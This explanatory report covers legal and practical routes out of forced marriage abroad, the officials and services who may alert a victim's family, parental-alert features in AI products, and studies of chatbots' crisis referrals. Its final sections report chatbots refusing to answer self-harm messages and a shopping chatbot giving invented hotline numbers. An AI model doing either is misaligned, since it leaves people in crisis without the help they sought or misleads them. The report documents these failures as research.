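An English court can put pressure on a parent in England who knows where someone has been taken abroad, even though it can't send officers to get them. In a case study from the British guidance, Camille's father took her to Afghanistan when she was 16 and told her that she would marry her cousin in two weeks. She messaged a friend on WhatsApp, the friend told a teacher, and the teacher called the Forced Marriage Unit. Social services then arranged for her mother in England to receive a forced marriage protection order intended to secure Camille's return, and Camille came home.

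Such an order can require relatives to bring the victim back, hand in their own passports, and let her speak to a consular officer. It works best when someone in England has influence over the people holding her and would face prison for disobeying. If both parents have settled in Pakistan, the order may have little effect unless a Pakistani court is willing to act.

For someone already abroad, the guidance recommends applying to the High Court rather than the ordinary family court. The High Court has wider powers, and authorities in some countries are more likely to recognise its orders.

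English criminal law also covers forced marriages abroad. It applies if the victim or the offender was in England or Wales at the time, or normally lives there. It also applies if both were outside the UK but at least one is a UK national. A father who lives in Leeds can therefore commit a crime under English law by forcing his daughter to marry in Lahore, even if both hold only Pakistani passports. Tricking someone into leaving the UK for a forced marriage is an offence in itself. Britain has had offences covering FGC abroad since 2003.

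British police can't arrest anyone in Pakistan on their own authority, so they often have to wait for suspects to return. West Midlands Police's *Three convicted of forcing young woman into marriage* (2026) describes a woman from the UK who lacked the capacity to consent to marriage. Police learned on 4 November 2024 that three people from Birmingham had taken her to Pakistan and forced her to marry. Officers found out that those involved would soon fly back, and detained suspects at Birmingham Airport three days later. A court did not convict the three until November 2026.

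Prosecution usually comes too late to stop a forced marriage. The threat of prosecution may persuade relatives to let the victim go, but it may also lead them to stay abroad and keep her there.

### Citizens, dual nationals and residents

Three women could live on the same street in Luton and have very different options once they are abroad.

| Nationality | In the UK | Abroad | To return to the UK |
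|---|---|---|---|
| British only | Forced Marriage Unit, police, courts | British consular staff | British passport or emergency travel document |
| British and Pakistani | The same | British consular staff; in Pakistan, subject to Pakistan's agreement | British passport or emergency travel document; Pakistan may have its own exit requirements |
| Pakistani only | The same | In Pakistan, local organisations and lawyers; elsewhere, the Pakistani consulate | Pakistani passport and valid UK immigration permission |

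Britain sometimes gives consular help to other Commonwealth nationals, generally when their own country has no embassy nearby. A Pakistani woman in Pakistan won't get this help, but the Forced Marriage Unit can still tell her about local organisations and advise professionals in the UK.

### Wives abandoned abroad

A woman who came to the UK on a spouse visa can lose her right to return while she is away. Suppose a husband takes his wife from Luton to visit her parents in Sylhet, keeps her passport and flies back alone. He may tell the Home Office that the marriage is over so that officials cancel her permission to live in the UK, or keep promising to arrange her return until that permission runs out.

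The Home Office treats transnational marriage abandonment as domestic abuse. Garden Court Chambers' *Landmark High Court ruling finds Home Office unlawfully discriminates against victims* describes AM, a Pakistani woman whose British husband deceived her into travelling to Pakistan. Six days after they arrived, he failed to return their daughter, a British citizen, from a visit. At the time, most women in AM's position were stranded because the immigration rules offered no way to apply from abroad.

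Since 31 January 2024, an abandoned spouse or partner has been able to apply from abroad for permission to settle permanently in the UK. Under the Home Office's *Appendix Victim of Domestic Abuse* (2026), officials should accept her account if it is "reasonably likely" to be true, a lower standard than for applicants inside the UK. She doesn't need a police report or medical evidence. She can still qualify if her permission has expired or her husband has had it cancelled, and officials shouldn't hold a long delay against her.

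She applies online with the "Return to the UK" form. She pays no fee if she is destitute, and officials can accept other proof of identity if her husband has her passport. She will usually have to give her fingerprints and may need a tuberculosis certificate, although officials can sometimes waive these requirements. If her husband set up her online immigration account, he could see messages about her application, so she should ask UK Visas and Immigration to secure the account before she relies on it.

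The route mainly covers partners of British citizens, of people settled in the UK and of refugees. It generally doesn't cover the wife of a foreign student or a daughter whose parents have left her abroad. It also doesn't determine who looks after a child. If the husband has taken the child back to England, the mother needs a family lawyer there as well as an immigration lawyer.

Nobody seems to know how many women this happens to. When asked about it in late 2024, a Home Office minister pointed to the published number of applications (Parallel Parliament, *Domestic Abuse*, 2024). That number leaves out every woman who has never heard of the route or can't get to a computer.

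### After a marriage or cutting

A forced marriage isn't automatically void. English law may recognise it if the wedding met the legal requirements of the country where it took place, even though the bride or groom didn't consent. Anyone forced to marry should therefore get legal advice about an annulment or divorce before assuming that they are single.

Of the 156 victims whose cases reached the Forced Marriage Unit after a marriage in 2025, 138 were in the UK. In many such cases, relatives press the victim to sponsor the new spouse's visa, so she should contact the Unit before she signs anything. The Unit won't pass information to the visa applicant without her explicit consent. But if the Home Office refuses the visa, the applicant has a right to know why, so she should ask what he might learn from the refusal.

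A girl who has been cut needs medical care first. If she is bleeding heavily, has a fever or can't urinate, she needs a doctor immediately, whatever her nationality. Then someone should ask about her sisters and cousins, because the family may plan to have them cut on the same trip. A protection order can still help bring the girl home.

The Unit supported 22 repatriations in 2025, up from five in 2024. A repatriation means a return to the UK or to the country where the person normally lives. The figure excludes people who returned under a protection order without the Unit's practical involvement, people who needed no help from the FCDO to return, and victims who needed nothing more after speaking to staff.

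The Unit gives the 22 as 5 per cent of its cases, but in most of its cases the victim was in the UK at the time of the referral. The 22 are about a quarter of the 85 victims who were overseas. This isn't a success rate, because the published figures don't show how many of the others returned by another route, chose to stay or were still trapped.

### A worked case in Pakistan

Sana, a hypothetical nineteen-year-old from Bradford, has British and Pakistani citizenship. Her parents are in Bradford, and her uncle is holding her in a village in Punjab. He has both her passports, and she can use a cousin's phone for a few minutes.

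1. Sana contacts British consular staff, either directly or through a friend. The FCDO's line, +44 20 7008 5000 (checked September 2026), is open day and night, and she should choose the option for consular services for British nationals. The Forced Marriage Unit's number is +44 20 7008 0151 (checked July 2026). It is open on weekdays from nine to five UK time, which in winter is two in the afternoon to ten at night in Pakistan.

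If she has only a minute, a message to a trusted friend in England may be more useful than a call that starts with an automated menu. She should give her full name, her location, the wedding date if she knows it, and a safe time to reply, and ask the friend not to contact her family. She should then delete the message or the record of the call.

2. Her friend rings the Unit, or the FCDO's line if the Unit is closed. *Stop forced marriage*, the government's public advice page, asks callers to say where the person has gone, when she was due back and when they last heard from her. The Unit then contacts the embassy. The friend shouldn't ring Sana's parents to check the story, and should ask the Unit before contacting anyone in Pakistan.

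3. Consular staff try to speak to Sana alone and ask whether she wants to leave. They agree a code word and find out when she can get out of the house. If she can't get out, they may need the Pakistani authorities to act, or a local lawyer can ask a high court to order her uncle to produce her.

4. Meanwhile, a lawyer in England prepares a High Court application against her parents. The lawyer and the Unit should agree on when the parents will receive the papers, because they could ring the uncle within minutes and he could move her.

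5. Once Sana is safe, consular staff issue an emergency travel document and help to arrange her flight. They should check in advance what Pakistani border officers will ask for. British police or social workers can meet her when she lands, in case relatives are waiting at the airport.

If Sana has only a Pakistani passport, the first thing to check is whether she is also British. Someone born in the UK to a British or settled parent is normally British from birth, even if nobody applied for a British passport. If she is British, the steps above still apply, although proving her nationality may take time.

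If she isn't British, consular staff can't arrange her rescue or give her a British travel document. Her friend should still ring the Unit, which can suggest organisations in Pakistan, but a Pakistani lawyer or women's organisation becomes the main contact. The High Court may still be able to make orders against her parents in Bradford, and forcing her to marry is a crime under English law if she normally lives in England.

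She would also need permission to re-enter the UK. Even indefinite permission to live there normally lapses after two years abroad, so her friend should contact an immigration lawyer straight away.

Whoever helps Sana should check the phone numbers first, because with only a few minutes on a borrowed phone, she may not have time to try a second one. One official leaflet, *What is forced marriage*, still gives an out-of-hours number ending in 1500, but the FCDO's current number ends in 5000.

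## Who might tell the family?

Sana's rescue depends partly on her uncle not hearing about it in time to move her. Many people outside a family can reveal such a plan to relatives. Some have a legal duty to contact the family, and others assume that any parent would want to help. Some AI products can now alert a parent too.

### Police who look for "missing" women

In Jordan, Kuwait, Qatar and Saudi Arabia, relatives can report a woman to the police as "absent" from home. Police may then arrest her and force her to go back, or officials may detain her without trial, according to Human Rights Watch's *Trapped* (2023), which covers 20 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. If a woman goes to the police there to report her brother, he may already have reported her as absent.

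These reports are one part of male guardianship, the rules and official practice that give a male relative authority over a woman's marriage, travel or housing. In August 2019 Saudi Arabia let women aged 21 and over get a passport and travel without a guardian's permission. But guardians could still file absence complaints, as The Business Standard's *Loopholes riddle Saudi reforms on ‘guardianship’ of women* reported later that year. In June 2021 the kingdom also stopped requiring immediate enforcement of court orders that send a disobedient woman home. Two years later Human Rights Watch still couldn't tell whether police practice had changed.

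Officials sometimes go further than the rules require. Qatar's interior ministry requires only unmarried Qatari women under 25 to have a guardian's permission to travel. But in September 2020, airport staff stopped a 30-year-old mother of five and insisted on phoning her father, even though she told them her husband had just dropped her off. Guardians can also get a court to ban a woman from travelling. Nobody has to tell her, so she may not find out until she is at the airport.

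A woman's family can sometimes still reach her after she leaves the country. In April 2017, Dina Ali Lasloom, a 24-year-old Saudi woman, was changing planes in Manila on her way to Australia when officials stopped her. Her uncles arrived and took her back to Saudi Arabia. For a woman in her position, following the usual advice to contact her own embassy could be very dangerous.

In Iran, a married woman needs her husband's permission to get a passport, and he can stop her from travelling even after agreeing to a trip. The authorities may also hand an unmarried girl back to her family. In May 2020, Romina Ashrafi's father killed her after the authorities found her and returned her to him, although she had told them she feared for her life. Within weeks, Iran approved a new child protection law, but it didn't change the penalty for fathers who kill their children.

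The UN mission in Afghanistan reported in December 2023 that when a woman complains of violence, Taliban officials sometimes ask her male relatives to promise not to harm her. To get that promise, they have to tell the relatives about the complaint. She then goes home with men who know what she said about them, and nobody independent will check whether they keep the promise.

### Couples who run away in India and Pakistan

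In India and Pakistan, parents often respond to an elopement by filing a kidnapping complaint, which obliges the police to look for their daughter. She can answer the accusation by telling a judge that she left freely, but her family will then know where and when she is due in court. Farzana Parveen's relatives beat her to death outside the Lahore High Court in May 2014, as she arrived to defend her husband against her father's complaint.

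In 2007, police escorting an Indian couple, Manoj and Babli, left them partway through a journey, although a court in Haryana had ordered officers to protect them. Babli's relatives pulled the couple off a bus and killed them. The judge who convicted the relatives in 2010 also criticised the police.

India's Supreme Court tried to prevent such failures in March 2018, in a case brought by the charity Shakti Vahini. It told the states to set up a special police cell and a 24-hour helpline in every district for couples under threat, and to consider opening safe houses. Some states have done much more than others. Before revealing any details, a couple should ask a lawyer or a women's organisation whether their district's cell exists and whether its officers have been known to phone parents.

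Official registration can also alert a couple's families. Under India's Special Marriage Act, which mixed-faith couples often use, a registrar displays the couple's names for 30 days so that anyone can object. The Delhi High Court ruled in 2009 that officials shouldn't send these notices to the couple's homes, and in 2021 the Allahabad High Court made the public notice optional in Uttar Pradesh. Uttarakhand's civil code, in force since January 2025, requires unmarried couples who live together to register, and the registrar must inform the parents if either partner is under 21. Opponents have challenged the code in court, so a couple there should check the current rule.

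### Shelters that need a guardian's signature

Many countries' shelters keep their addresses secret and let residents leave when they like, but a woman in one of Saudi Arabia's state "care homes" (Dar al-Re'aya) can't leave without her male guardian's consent, even if he is the man she ran from. The homes hold girls and young women whom the authorities regard as delinquent or whose guardians accuse them of disobedience. They are also the only national institutions open to victims of domestic abuse, according to *Girls' and Women's 'Care Institutions' in Saudi Arabia* by ALQST, a Saudi human rights group in London.

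In May 2025 the Guardian published six months of interviews about these homes. Middle East Eye's *Saudi women held in 'hellish' secretive care homes, finds report* reports that the homes hold hundreds of women. The New Arab's *Saudi Arabia placing women in ‘rehabilitation jails’* recounts that Layla, a former resident, told the Guardian she had ended up in one after complaining to the police about abuse by male relatives and writing about women's rights online. A Saudi spokesperson rejected the accusations and described the homes as support for vulnerable women and children.

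Outsiders can't easily check either account. In New Lines' *Saudi Arabia’s Houses of Horror for Disobedient Women*, the Saudi scholar Hala Al Dosari explains that women usually can't talk about the homes until years after they leave, once they are somewhere safe, so some of the testimony may be out of date. But in 2014 activists asked the king to end the guardian's role, without success, and the recent accounts describe much the same rule. Saudi Gazette's *Women aged above 30 years are free to leave care homes* (2018) reports a ministry official's announcement that capable women over 30 could leave by themselves. That applied to "hospitality homes", separate institutions for convicted women whose families had rejected them, and would not have helped a 22-year-old in Dar al-Re'aya.

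Jordan used to imprison women for their own protection when relatives had threatened to kill them. Provincial governors did this under a 1954 law that lets them detain people without trial, and they held some women for more than ten years. A woman could usually get out only if a male relative signed a guarantee of her safety, and some relatives signed and then killed the woman.

In July 2018 the Jordanian government opened Dar Amneh, a shelter for women at risk of honour killings, and began moving women there from prison. This was an improvement, but Amnesty International found in October 2019 that governors were still detaining women whose families had reported them absent, and still expected a male relative to collect them. A local lawyer or women's organisation may be able to get a woman into the shelter without first sending her to a governor's office, where she could be detained.

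A cheap hotel isn't a dependable alternative. Human Rights Watch found that some hotels in Egypt, Iraq, Kuwait, Morocco, Qatar and Yemen turned women away if they had no male guardian with them. Egypt banned such discrimination in February 2023, but the same regulations refer to "customs and traditions", which a hotel manager could use as an excuse to refuse a woman a room.

Before a woman enters any shelter, someone should ask its staff whom they notify when she arrives and who has to agree before she can leave.

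### Mediators, interpreters and community leaders

Samia Sarwar's family wouldn't accept her divorce. In April 1999, while living in a shelter in Lahore, she agreed to meet only her mother, at her lawyer's office, to collect the divorce papers. Her mother brought a man who shot Samia dead. The shelter had kept her whereabouts secret, but because of the meeting, her family knew when and where to find her.

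The British statutory guidance on forced marriage tells professionals not to attempt mediation or family counselling, and warns that relatives have murdered victims during mediation. Australia's support programme allows mediation if it is safe. If Australian caseworkers apply that condition strictly, the two policies differ less than they seem to. But a father who wants to get out of the marriage arrangement and one who wants to find out where his daughter lives could sound alike on the phone, so the British rule is the better default for anyone without specialist training.

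Religious leaders can put pressure on a woman without meaning her harm. Two Lebanese women told Human Rights Watch in 2013 that their local bishops had advised them not to leave violent husbands, because a church court could hold their leaving against them and take away their children. The bishops may have described the court accurately. Even so, a woman who hears this from a bishop is unlikely to feel she can ask him to keep her plans secret.

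Interpreters hear what the caller says, and in a small language community they may know her family. The British guidance therefore rules out relatives, friends and community leaders as interpreters. A telephone interpreter in another city is usually safer, and the adviser can leave out the caller's surname and home town. The guidance also warns that families have traced people through taxi drivers, shopkeepers, and staff with access to benefit, housing or medical records. A relative with such access could look up the caller's new address, so the caller should ask each office that holds her records to restrict access to them.

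### What went wrong for Banaz Mahmod

Britain had specialist charities and experienced detectives when Banaz Mahmod, a 20-year-old from south London, asked the police for help. She had left a violent husband and fallen in love with a man her family rejected. In December 2005 she gave officers a letter naming the men she believed would kill her. On New Year's Eve her father tried to kill her, and she escaped by breaking a window. The officer who spoke to her thought she was being melodramatic and considered charging her with damaging the window.

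She went back to her family. On 23 January 2006 she reported more threats but turned down a safe place to stay because she thought she would be all right at home with her mother. Her relatives had her murdered the next day. Courts later convicted her father, her uncle and three other men.

Her family already knew about the relationship, so nobody needed to tell them. The police failed her mainly by not believing her when she was most willing to leave. The police complaints commission reported in 2008 that both forces she dealt with had let her down through delays, poor supervision and a lack of understanding.

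Official practice has since changed. The "one chance" rule, mentioned at the start in its Scottish form, now appears throughout British guidance. Staff should use the first meeting to find out how to contact the woman safely, and they mustn't visit her family, ring the home number or write to the house. When relatives report an adult missing, police should find out privately whether she left by choice. They can then tell the family that she is safe without giving her address. The guidance also warns that relatives may accuse a runaway of theft so that the police will find her.

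Officers can only follow these rules if they recognise that a case calls for them. In 2015 inspectors judged only three of the 43 forces in England and Wales well prepared for honour-based abuse in every area they examined. The Women and Equalities Committee noted that some forces had no way to flag such cases on their systems. An officer who picks up an unflagged file may treat it as an ordinary missing teenager case and phone the girl's father. Forces have had to report honour-based offences to the Home Office since 2019–20, which gives them a reason to flag cases, but the national totals don't measure whether officers check for the flag.

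### When a professional has to report

In England and Wales, teachers and regulated health and social care professionals must tell the police if they learn that a girl under 18 has undergone FGC. The duty, which began in October 2015, applies when the girl tells them or when they see physical signs during their work. It doesn't apply to adult women or to girls who only seem to be at risk, though other child protection rules protect those girls. Professionals should normally report by the end of the next working day, and they must report even if the girl objects.

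Under the duty, a teacher must tell the police but does not have to tell the parents. Official guidance suggests explaining the report to the girl or her family, unless this could put someone at risk of serious harm. The parents will probably find out anyway once social workers or detectives start asking about her younger sisters.

There is a good case for the duty to report. A nine-year-old can't be expected to decide whether to start an investigation into her mother, and a compulsory report lets everyone say truthfully that she didn't choose it. The duty also stops a nervous teacher from keeping quiet out of politeness. The report may be the only protection for a five-year-old sister who hasn't been cut.

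But the duty may also make people less willing to talk. In interviews published by University of Bristol researchers in 2019, Somali families in the city said schools and health staff treated them as suspects, and some had become warier of services. The study was small and can't show how many women avoided a doctor. People can also confuse the duty to report to the police with the NHS's collection of FGC statistics, which covered 32,740 women and girls between April 2015 and December 2022, according to the Women and Equalities Committee. Midwives could prevent some of this fear by explaining that an adult patient's record isn't a report to the police.

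Under German law, a child who asks the local youth office (*Jugendamt*) to take her in has a right to immediate protection. The office must then inform her parents without delay and discuss the danger with them. If they object, the office must either return her, if it thinks she would be safe, or ask the family court to decide.

Without this rule, officials could hide a child from parents who had done nothing wrong, and those parents couldn't challenge the decision in court because they wouldn't know about it. Most parents whose child runs away are frightened for her. But for a sixteen-year-old who has fled an engagement, the danger begins when someone calls her parents. The office can keep her address from them, and it should arrange a secret placement before anyone calls.

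She can also get advice before any of this begins. German law entitles children to counselling without their parents' knowledge if telling the parents would defeat the purpose of the counselling. So before a girl in Cologne asks the *Jugendamt* to take her in, she can ask it what would happen next. She might ask anonymously or have a school social worker ask for her.

English social workers also normally involve parents, but not when this would put the child at greater risk. A girl of 16 or 17 can agree to stay in council accommodation even if her parents object.

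### What helplines keep confidential

A helpline adviser is usually freer to keep a secret than a teacher or social worker. Karma Nirvana promises never to speak to a caller's family or community. The helpline breaks confidentiality only to inform the emergency services if it believes someone is in immediate danger, according to Find Helpline's *Karma Nirvana Helpline*.

The exception is easy to defend. If a caller whispers that her brother is outside the door with a knife, the adviser should put her safety before her privacy. But neighbours who see a police car outside the house will know that somebody called. A caller can reduce this risk by agreeing with the adviser early on what the police should know, such as which relative is dangerous and what excuse officers could give for knocking. Withholding her number and location protects her secret, but the helpline may then have nowhere to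 send the police.

General youth lines may call for help in a wider range of situations. Casey (2026), in *Helpline spunout.ie reports rise in AI chatbot referrals of young people*, describes an Irish messaging service that contacts the emergency services when its staff can't calm someone down. Chatbots are sending it more young people, and they arrive more distressed. A girl who is frantic about her engagement could set off an unexpected emergency response. Before she gives her name, she can ask what would make the service contact somebody else.

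The police may also pass a victim's details to the immigration authorities. In December 2020 three British policing bodies concluded that this sharing was causing serious harm, and recommended that forces stop doing it in domestic abuse cases. The government declined to ban it. The Domestic Abuse Commissioner for England and Wales reported in 2023 that every force had shared at least one victim's details over a three-year period. Sharing a woman's details can have the same result as telling her family if officials deport her to the town where her uncles live. Husbands also threaten wives with deportation to keep them quiet. For a woman with insecure immigration status, an immigration adviser or a charity such as Southall Black Sisters is therefore a better first call than the police, unless she is in immediate danger.

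The most ordinary way for a family to find out is through her phone, without any official telling them. A brother who picks it up can read the call log, the browser history and her conversations with a chatbot.

### AI products that alert a parent

Some companies now contact a third person when a conversation worries them. They designed these alerts mainly for suicide risk, and forced marriage isn't a trigger for any of them. But British guidance lists self-harm and attempted suicide among the warning signs of forced marriage, so a girl desperate to avoid a wedding may well write something that triggers an alert.

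| Product or law | What triggers an alert | Who receives it | If the family is the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, teenager's account linked to a parent's | Serious self-harm concern, signs of disordered eating, or certain action over violence | The linked parent or guardian | No published exception |
| ChatGPT's Trusted Contact, for adults | Serious concern about suicide | One adult whom the user has chosen | The user can choose someone outside the family |
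| Meta AI, teenager under Instagram supervision | Signs of suicide or self-harm, even if ambiguous | The supervising parent | No published exception |
| California's law on companion chatbots, from July 2027 | Credible and imminent threat of a child's suicide or self-harm | The linked parent, unless the company offers direct access to a helpline instead | No alert if it risks serious harm to the child |

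ChatGPT can alert a parent only if the teenager has agreed to link their accounts. This is weak protection for a girl whose father can make linking a condition of having a phone. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, trained staff review concerns about self-harm or eating before any alert goes out. The parent then gets a short description of the type of concern, but not the conversation. Even so, an alert that his daughter may be thinking of harming herself would show a controlling father that she has been talking to someone, and he could demand to know what about.

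She can unlink the accounts at any time, which ends the alerts, but the system then notifies her parent. If she unlinks them the night before she plans to leave, the notification warns her family.

In July 2026 OpenAI added a parental alert for when it bans a teenager's account over violent activity. An update to *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), the Swedish edition of OpenAI's launch announcement, says that general anger and fictional writing shouldn't count. OpenAI has since begun adding notices for conversations that ChatGPT ends over a serious concern about violence. A girl who writes that she will stab her cousin if he comes near her on the wedding night could conceivably trigger one, even though she is describing self-defence.

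The argument for alerting parents is strong in the cases the companies had in mind. Most parents of a suicidal teenager would do all they can to help, and they can lock away the pills that night. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) accepts that some alerts will be false alarms but argues that this is better than staying silent. Similarly, Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) explains that its reviewers will alert the parent when a teenager's meaning is unclear.

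An accurate alert can endanger a girl whose parents are planning to force her to marry. The reasoning above considers only the awkward family conversation that a false alarm might cause. A human reviewer might notice that she is afraid of her father and withhold the alert. Neither company's rules forbid this, but neither company has promised it, so she can't rely on it.

It is also impossible to predict when an alert will arrive. In tests for Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), researchers wrote explicitly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no parent received an alert. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) gives the overall count and reports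 that OpenAI disputes the findings. If the researchers are right, the system misses many teenagers whose parents could help. It may also be more likely to alert parents about a girl who has confided in ChatGPT for a month than about one who mentions suicide once.

Adults have more control. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets a user name one adult, who must accept the role. ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify this person, and staff then review the conversation, aiming to finish within an hour. A woman can pick a colleague instead of a relative. The risk is that the person she chose is no longer safe to tell. If she named her sister, who has since sided with their parents, she needs to change the contact before she writes about how she feels.

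California's new statute on companion chatbots, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), includes the missing exception. When a child is about to attempt suicide, companies can notify a linked parent only if this doesn't risk serious harm to the child, and they must tell the child that they are doing so. Alternatively, they can connect the child directly to a crisis line without notifying a parent.

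The exception does not cover cases where a company learns that a child has seriously harmed herself because of her conversations with the chatbot. The company must then notify a parent "if practicable", and this part of the law makes no exception for dangerous parents. The law also forbids chatbots from encouraging children to hide that they use them. Another clause protects age-appropriate information about abuse, but a cautious company might still stop its chatbot from telling a girl to delete a conversation that her brother could find. Courts or regulators will have to decide how the two clauses fit together.

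Other companies avoid the problem by excluding children. According to ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents* (2026), Anthropic limits its chatbot Claude to adults and disables accounts that show signs of belonging to a minor. Nobody would contact the father of a sixteen-year-old who mentions her age while asking for help, but she could lose access to the conversation.

The next step may be to send the police. Meta is building a way to contact the emergency services when an adult or teenager using Meta AI seems about to attempt suicide. In one year, it made more than 19,000 such referrals worldwide over posts on Facebook and Instagram. In Leeds, officers who know about honour-based abuse could ask to see the young woman alone. In a country where police return women to their guardians, her father may answer the door and the officers may tell him why they have come.

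## How often do chatbots give wrong, outdated or missing contacts?

Forced marriage doesn't trigger any of these companies' alerts, so a girl who tells a chatbot about her engagement will usually get only a written reply. Her safety may then depend on whether that reply includes a phone number and who answers when she calls.

Researchers have tested chatbots' referrals mainly with messages about suicide, and less often with questions about violent partners. In these tests, chatbots often gave real phone numbers for the wrong country. There is much less evidence about invented and outdated numbers, and none of the tests cited here covers forced marriage, FGC or honour-based abuse.

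### Five kinds of error

An invented contact is a number or service that never existed. A chatbot may give a made-up number under a real charity's name, which makes the number more convincing.

A chatbot might give an outdated contact, such as the number that Sweden's national women's line replaced in 2025. This error can be harmless if the old number still reaches the service, as some do, but it can be serious if it doesn't.

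A chatbot can also give a real, current contact for the wrong country. A girl in Manchester may be unable to reach an American hotline. If she gets through, the adviser probably won't know that an English court can order her parents to hand over her passport.

A contact with the wrong remit is in the right country but deals with a different problem. For example, volunteers on a suicide line may listen well but have never heard of a forced marriage protection order. A girl who is suicidal because she is being forced to marry needs both the suicide line and a forced marriage service.

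Some replies contain no contact details. The chatbot may refuse to discuss the subject, offer only sympathy, or tell a user to speak to someone she trusts. That advice could put her at risk if, for example, she confides in an aunt who might tell her father.

A contact can be free of all five errors and still endanger the person seeking help, because the staff might call her parents. None of the tests checked for this risk.

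### Numbers for another country

Wojciech Pichowicz, Marek Kotas and Patryk Piotrowski measured this error in 2025 by testing 29 chatbots, 24 of them mental health apps. According to Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis*, they sent each chatbot increasingly alarming messages based on a standard scale for assessing suicide risk. The messages began with the writer feeling very depressed and ended with the writer about to take a bottle of pills.

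The journalist Sam Nichols reported in Scienceline that 18 of the 23 chatbots that advised emergency help first gave a number for another country. Most chatbots gave American numbers. Even after researchers gave a location, only slightly more than half of the chatbots produced the right emergency number. The researchers judged 15 of the 29 chatbots marginal, 14 inadequate and none adequate.

Most of these chatbots were specialist apps, so the result may not apply to ChatGPT or Gemini. But emergency numbers are about the easiest contacts to get right, because each country has only a few, they rarely change, and travel guides print them. A chatbot that gets the ambulance number wrong is unlikely to identify the local charity that can help someone escape a forced marriage.

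For *Chatbots are struggling with suicide hotline numbers* (The Verge, December 2025), Robert Hart, a reporter in London, told 11 chatbots about thoughts of self-harm and asked for a crisis line number. ChatGPT and Gemini immediately gave suitable British numbers. Character.AI, Claude and DeepSeek gave American ones, though some added a few international numbers or asked for a location. Three mental health apps, Ash, Earkick and Therachat, also gave American numbers.

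Meta AI refused to answer until Hart removed the explicit mention of self-harm, then gave phone numbers for Florida. Grok also refused, but named an international association for suicide prevention. Replika ignored the message and talked about its own name, then gave British numbers when Hart asked again.

This was a small test with one main request, and a chatbot may answer the same request differently another day. Some products have also changed. Meta told Hart it had fixed a technical fault, and Ash had added a pop-up with local services by the time of a second test. The chatbots generally gave suitable contacts once told that Hart was in the UK, so naming the country in the first message should help.

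Someone in danger may not think of that, or may not get a second chance. Ashleigh Golden, a clinician Hart interviewed, warned that people in acute distress may give up instead of working out what went wrong.

ChatGPT and Gemini changed their lists when Hart used a VPN, a tool that can make a device appear to be in another country. Tailoring lists to location helps when the apparent location is the real one. But a girl in Leeds who uses a VPN to hide her browsing from her brothers could get Dutch numbers if it makes her appear to be in the Netherlands. If her parents have taken her to Lahore, a chatbot that goes only by location might list Pakistani services and leave out the British consulate, because her internet connection doesn't show her nationality.

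### Invented and outdated numbers

The clearest examples of invented numbers come from Amazon's shopping chatbot, Rufus. Futurism tested it by posing as a suicidal customer looking for products. Rufus often recommended a suicide line but frequently gave the wrong number. The two false numbers Futurism printed have 11 digits, one more than a normal American number. Calling at least one of them led to an automated error message.

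In the reply with the invented number, Rufus also called the service the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, a name the United States dropped in 2022. At other times Rufus gave the correct number, so a tester who tried it only once could easily have missed the problem.

After Futurism contacted Amazon, Rufus frequently returned what looked like a prewritten message with the right suicide line. Such a message can prevent one well-known error, but it doesn't help someone who asks about a forced marriage. Futurism didn't publish a count of right and wrong answers, so its test can't show how often Rufus invented numbers.

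The extra digit at least made the mistake obvious. If a chatbot invented a British number of the right length, the caller might reach a private house or a shop. She would have to work out whether the person who answered was an adviser before explaining why she was calling.

There is even less evidence about outdated numbers. *An Examination of Generative AI Response to Suicide Inquires* looked at three early chatbots: Bard, Bing Chat and ChatGPT 3.5. All three gave a suicide hotline number, but only Bing Chat gave 988, the new American short number (checked December 2025). The other two may have given the older, longer number. That number still worked when The Verge listed it in December 2025, so giving it would have done callers little harm.

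The companies have since replaced all three chatbots. To measure the current error rate, researchers would have to check each contact against the service's own page on the day of the test, and preferably ring the number. No test cited here included this check for specialist services.

### Replies without a contact

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of crisis replies. It comes from Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 English conversations about suicide and self-harm, and specified what a good reply to each one should do. The researchers ran 25 models through the conversations and used three AI judges to mark the replies, after checking the judges against clinicians.

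The researchers' main result is that in 35.3 per cent of the conversations in which a model fully recognised the crisis, it missed at least one action that the clinicians had specified for getting help, such as naming a particular crisis service. The researchers examined 200 of these incomplete conversations and found that the model still offered some route to human help in 94.5 per cent of them. It named a crisis line or emergency service in about 77 per cent, and offered no help at all in only 5.5 per cent.

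Together, the two figures suggest that models offered no route to help in about 2 per cent of the conversations in which they recognised the crisis. This estimate is rough because it rests on only 11 conversations. It also excludes the roughly one-third of conversations in which the model didn't meet every criterion for recognising the crisis.

The strongest model missed a specified action in 15.9 per cent of the conversations it recognised, and the weakest in 69.6 per cent. Another model returned nothing in 7.5 per cent of conversations, including about a third of those that followed a pattern of escalation but fewer than 1 per cent of those about planning a suicide. An agitated user could therefore be more likely than a calmer one to get no reply.

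In about a fifth of the longer conversations the researchers examined, a way to get help appeared early but was missing from the final reply. Most users could scroll back to find it, but someone who deletes messages as she goes so that her brother won't see them would have lost it.

Rein and colleagues also come closest to measuring how often chatbots suggest services with the wrong remit, because the clinicians asked for services that suited each situation. But the 35 per cent figure combines unsuitable services with missing ones, and the criteria assume that the user is in the United States.

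Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* describes a study in which researchers posed as teenagers dealing with self-harm, sexual assault or a substance use disorder. General chatbots failed to refer them to appropriate resources in about 25 per cent of conversations. This figure isn't comparable with the estimate of 2 per cent, since a general suggestion to seek help might count as a route in one study but not as an appropriate referral in the other. But the teenagers' stories are closer to forced marriage in that a suicide line isn't the obvious contact for all of them.

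A chatbot may also fail to notice that someone needs a contact. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review of earlier research, cites evidence that chatbots sometimes display crisis resources in lower-risk cases but miss more obvious cases of high risk. In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues tested five models on 2,046 crisis messages and found that all five handled indirect signals poorly. The researchers rated how appropriate the replies were but didn't report whether the phone numbers were correct.

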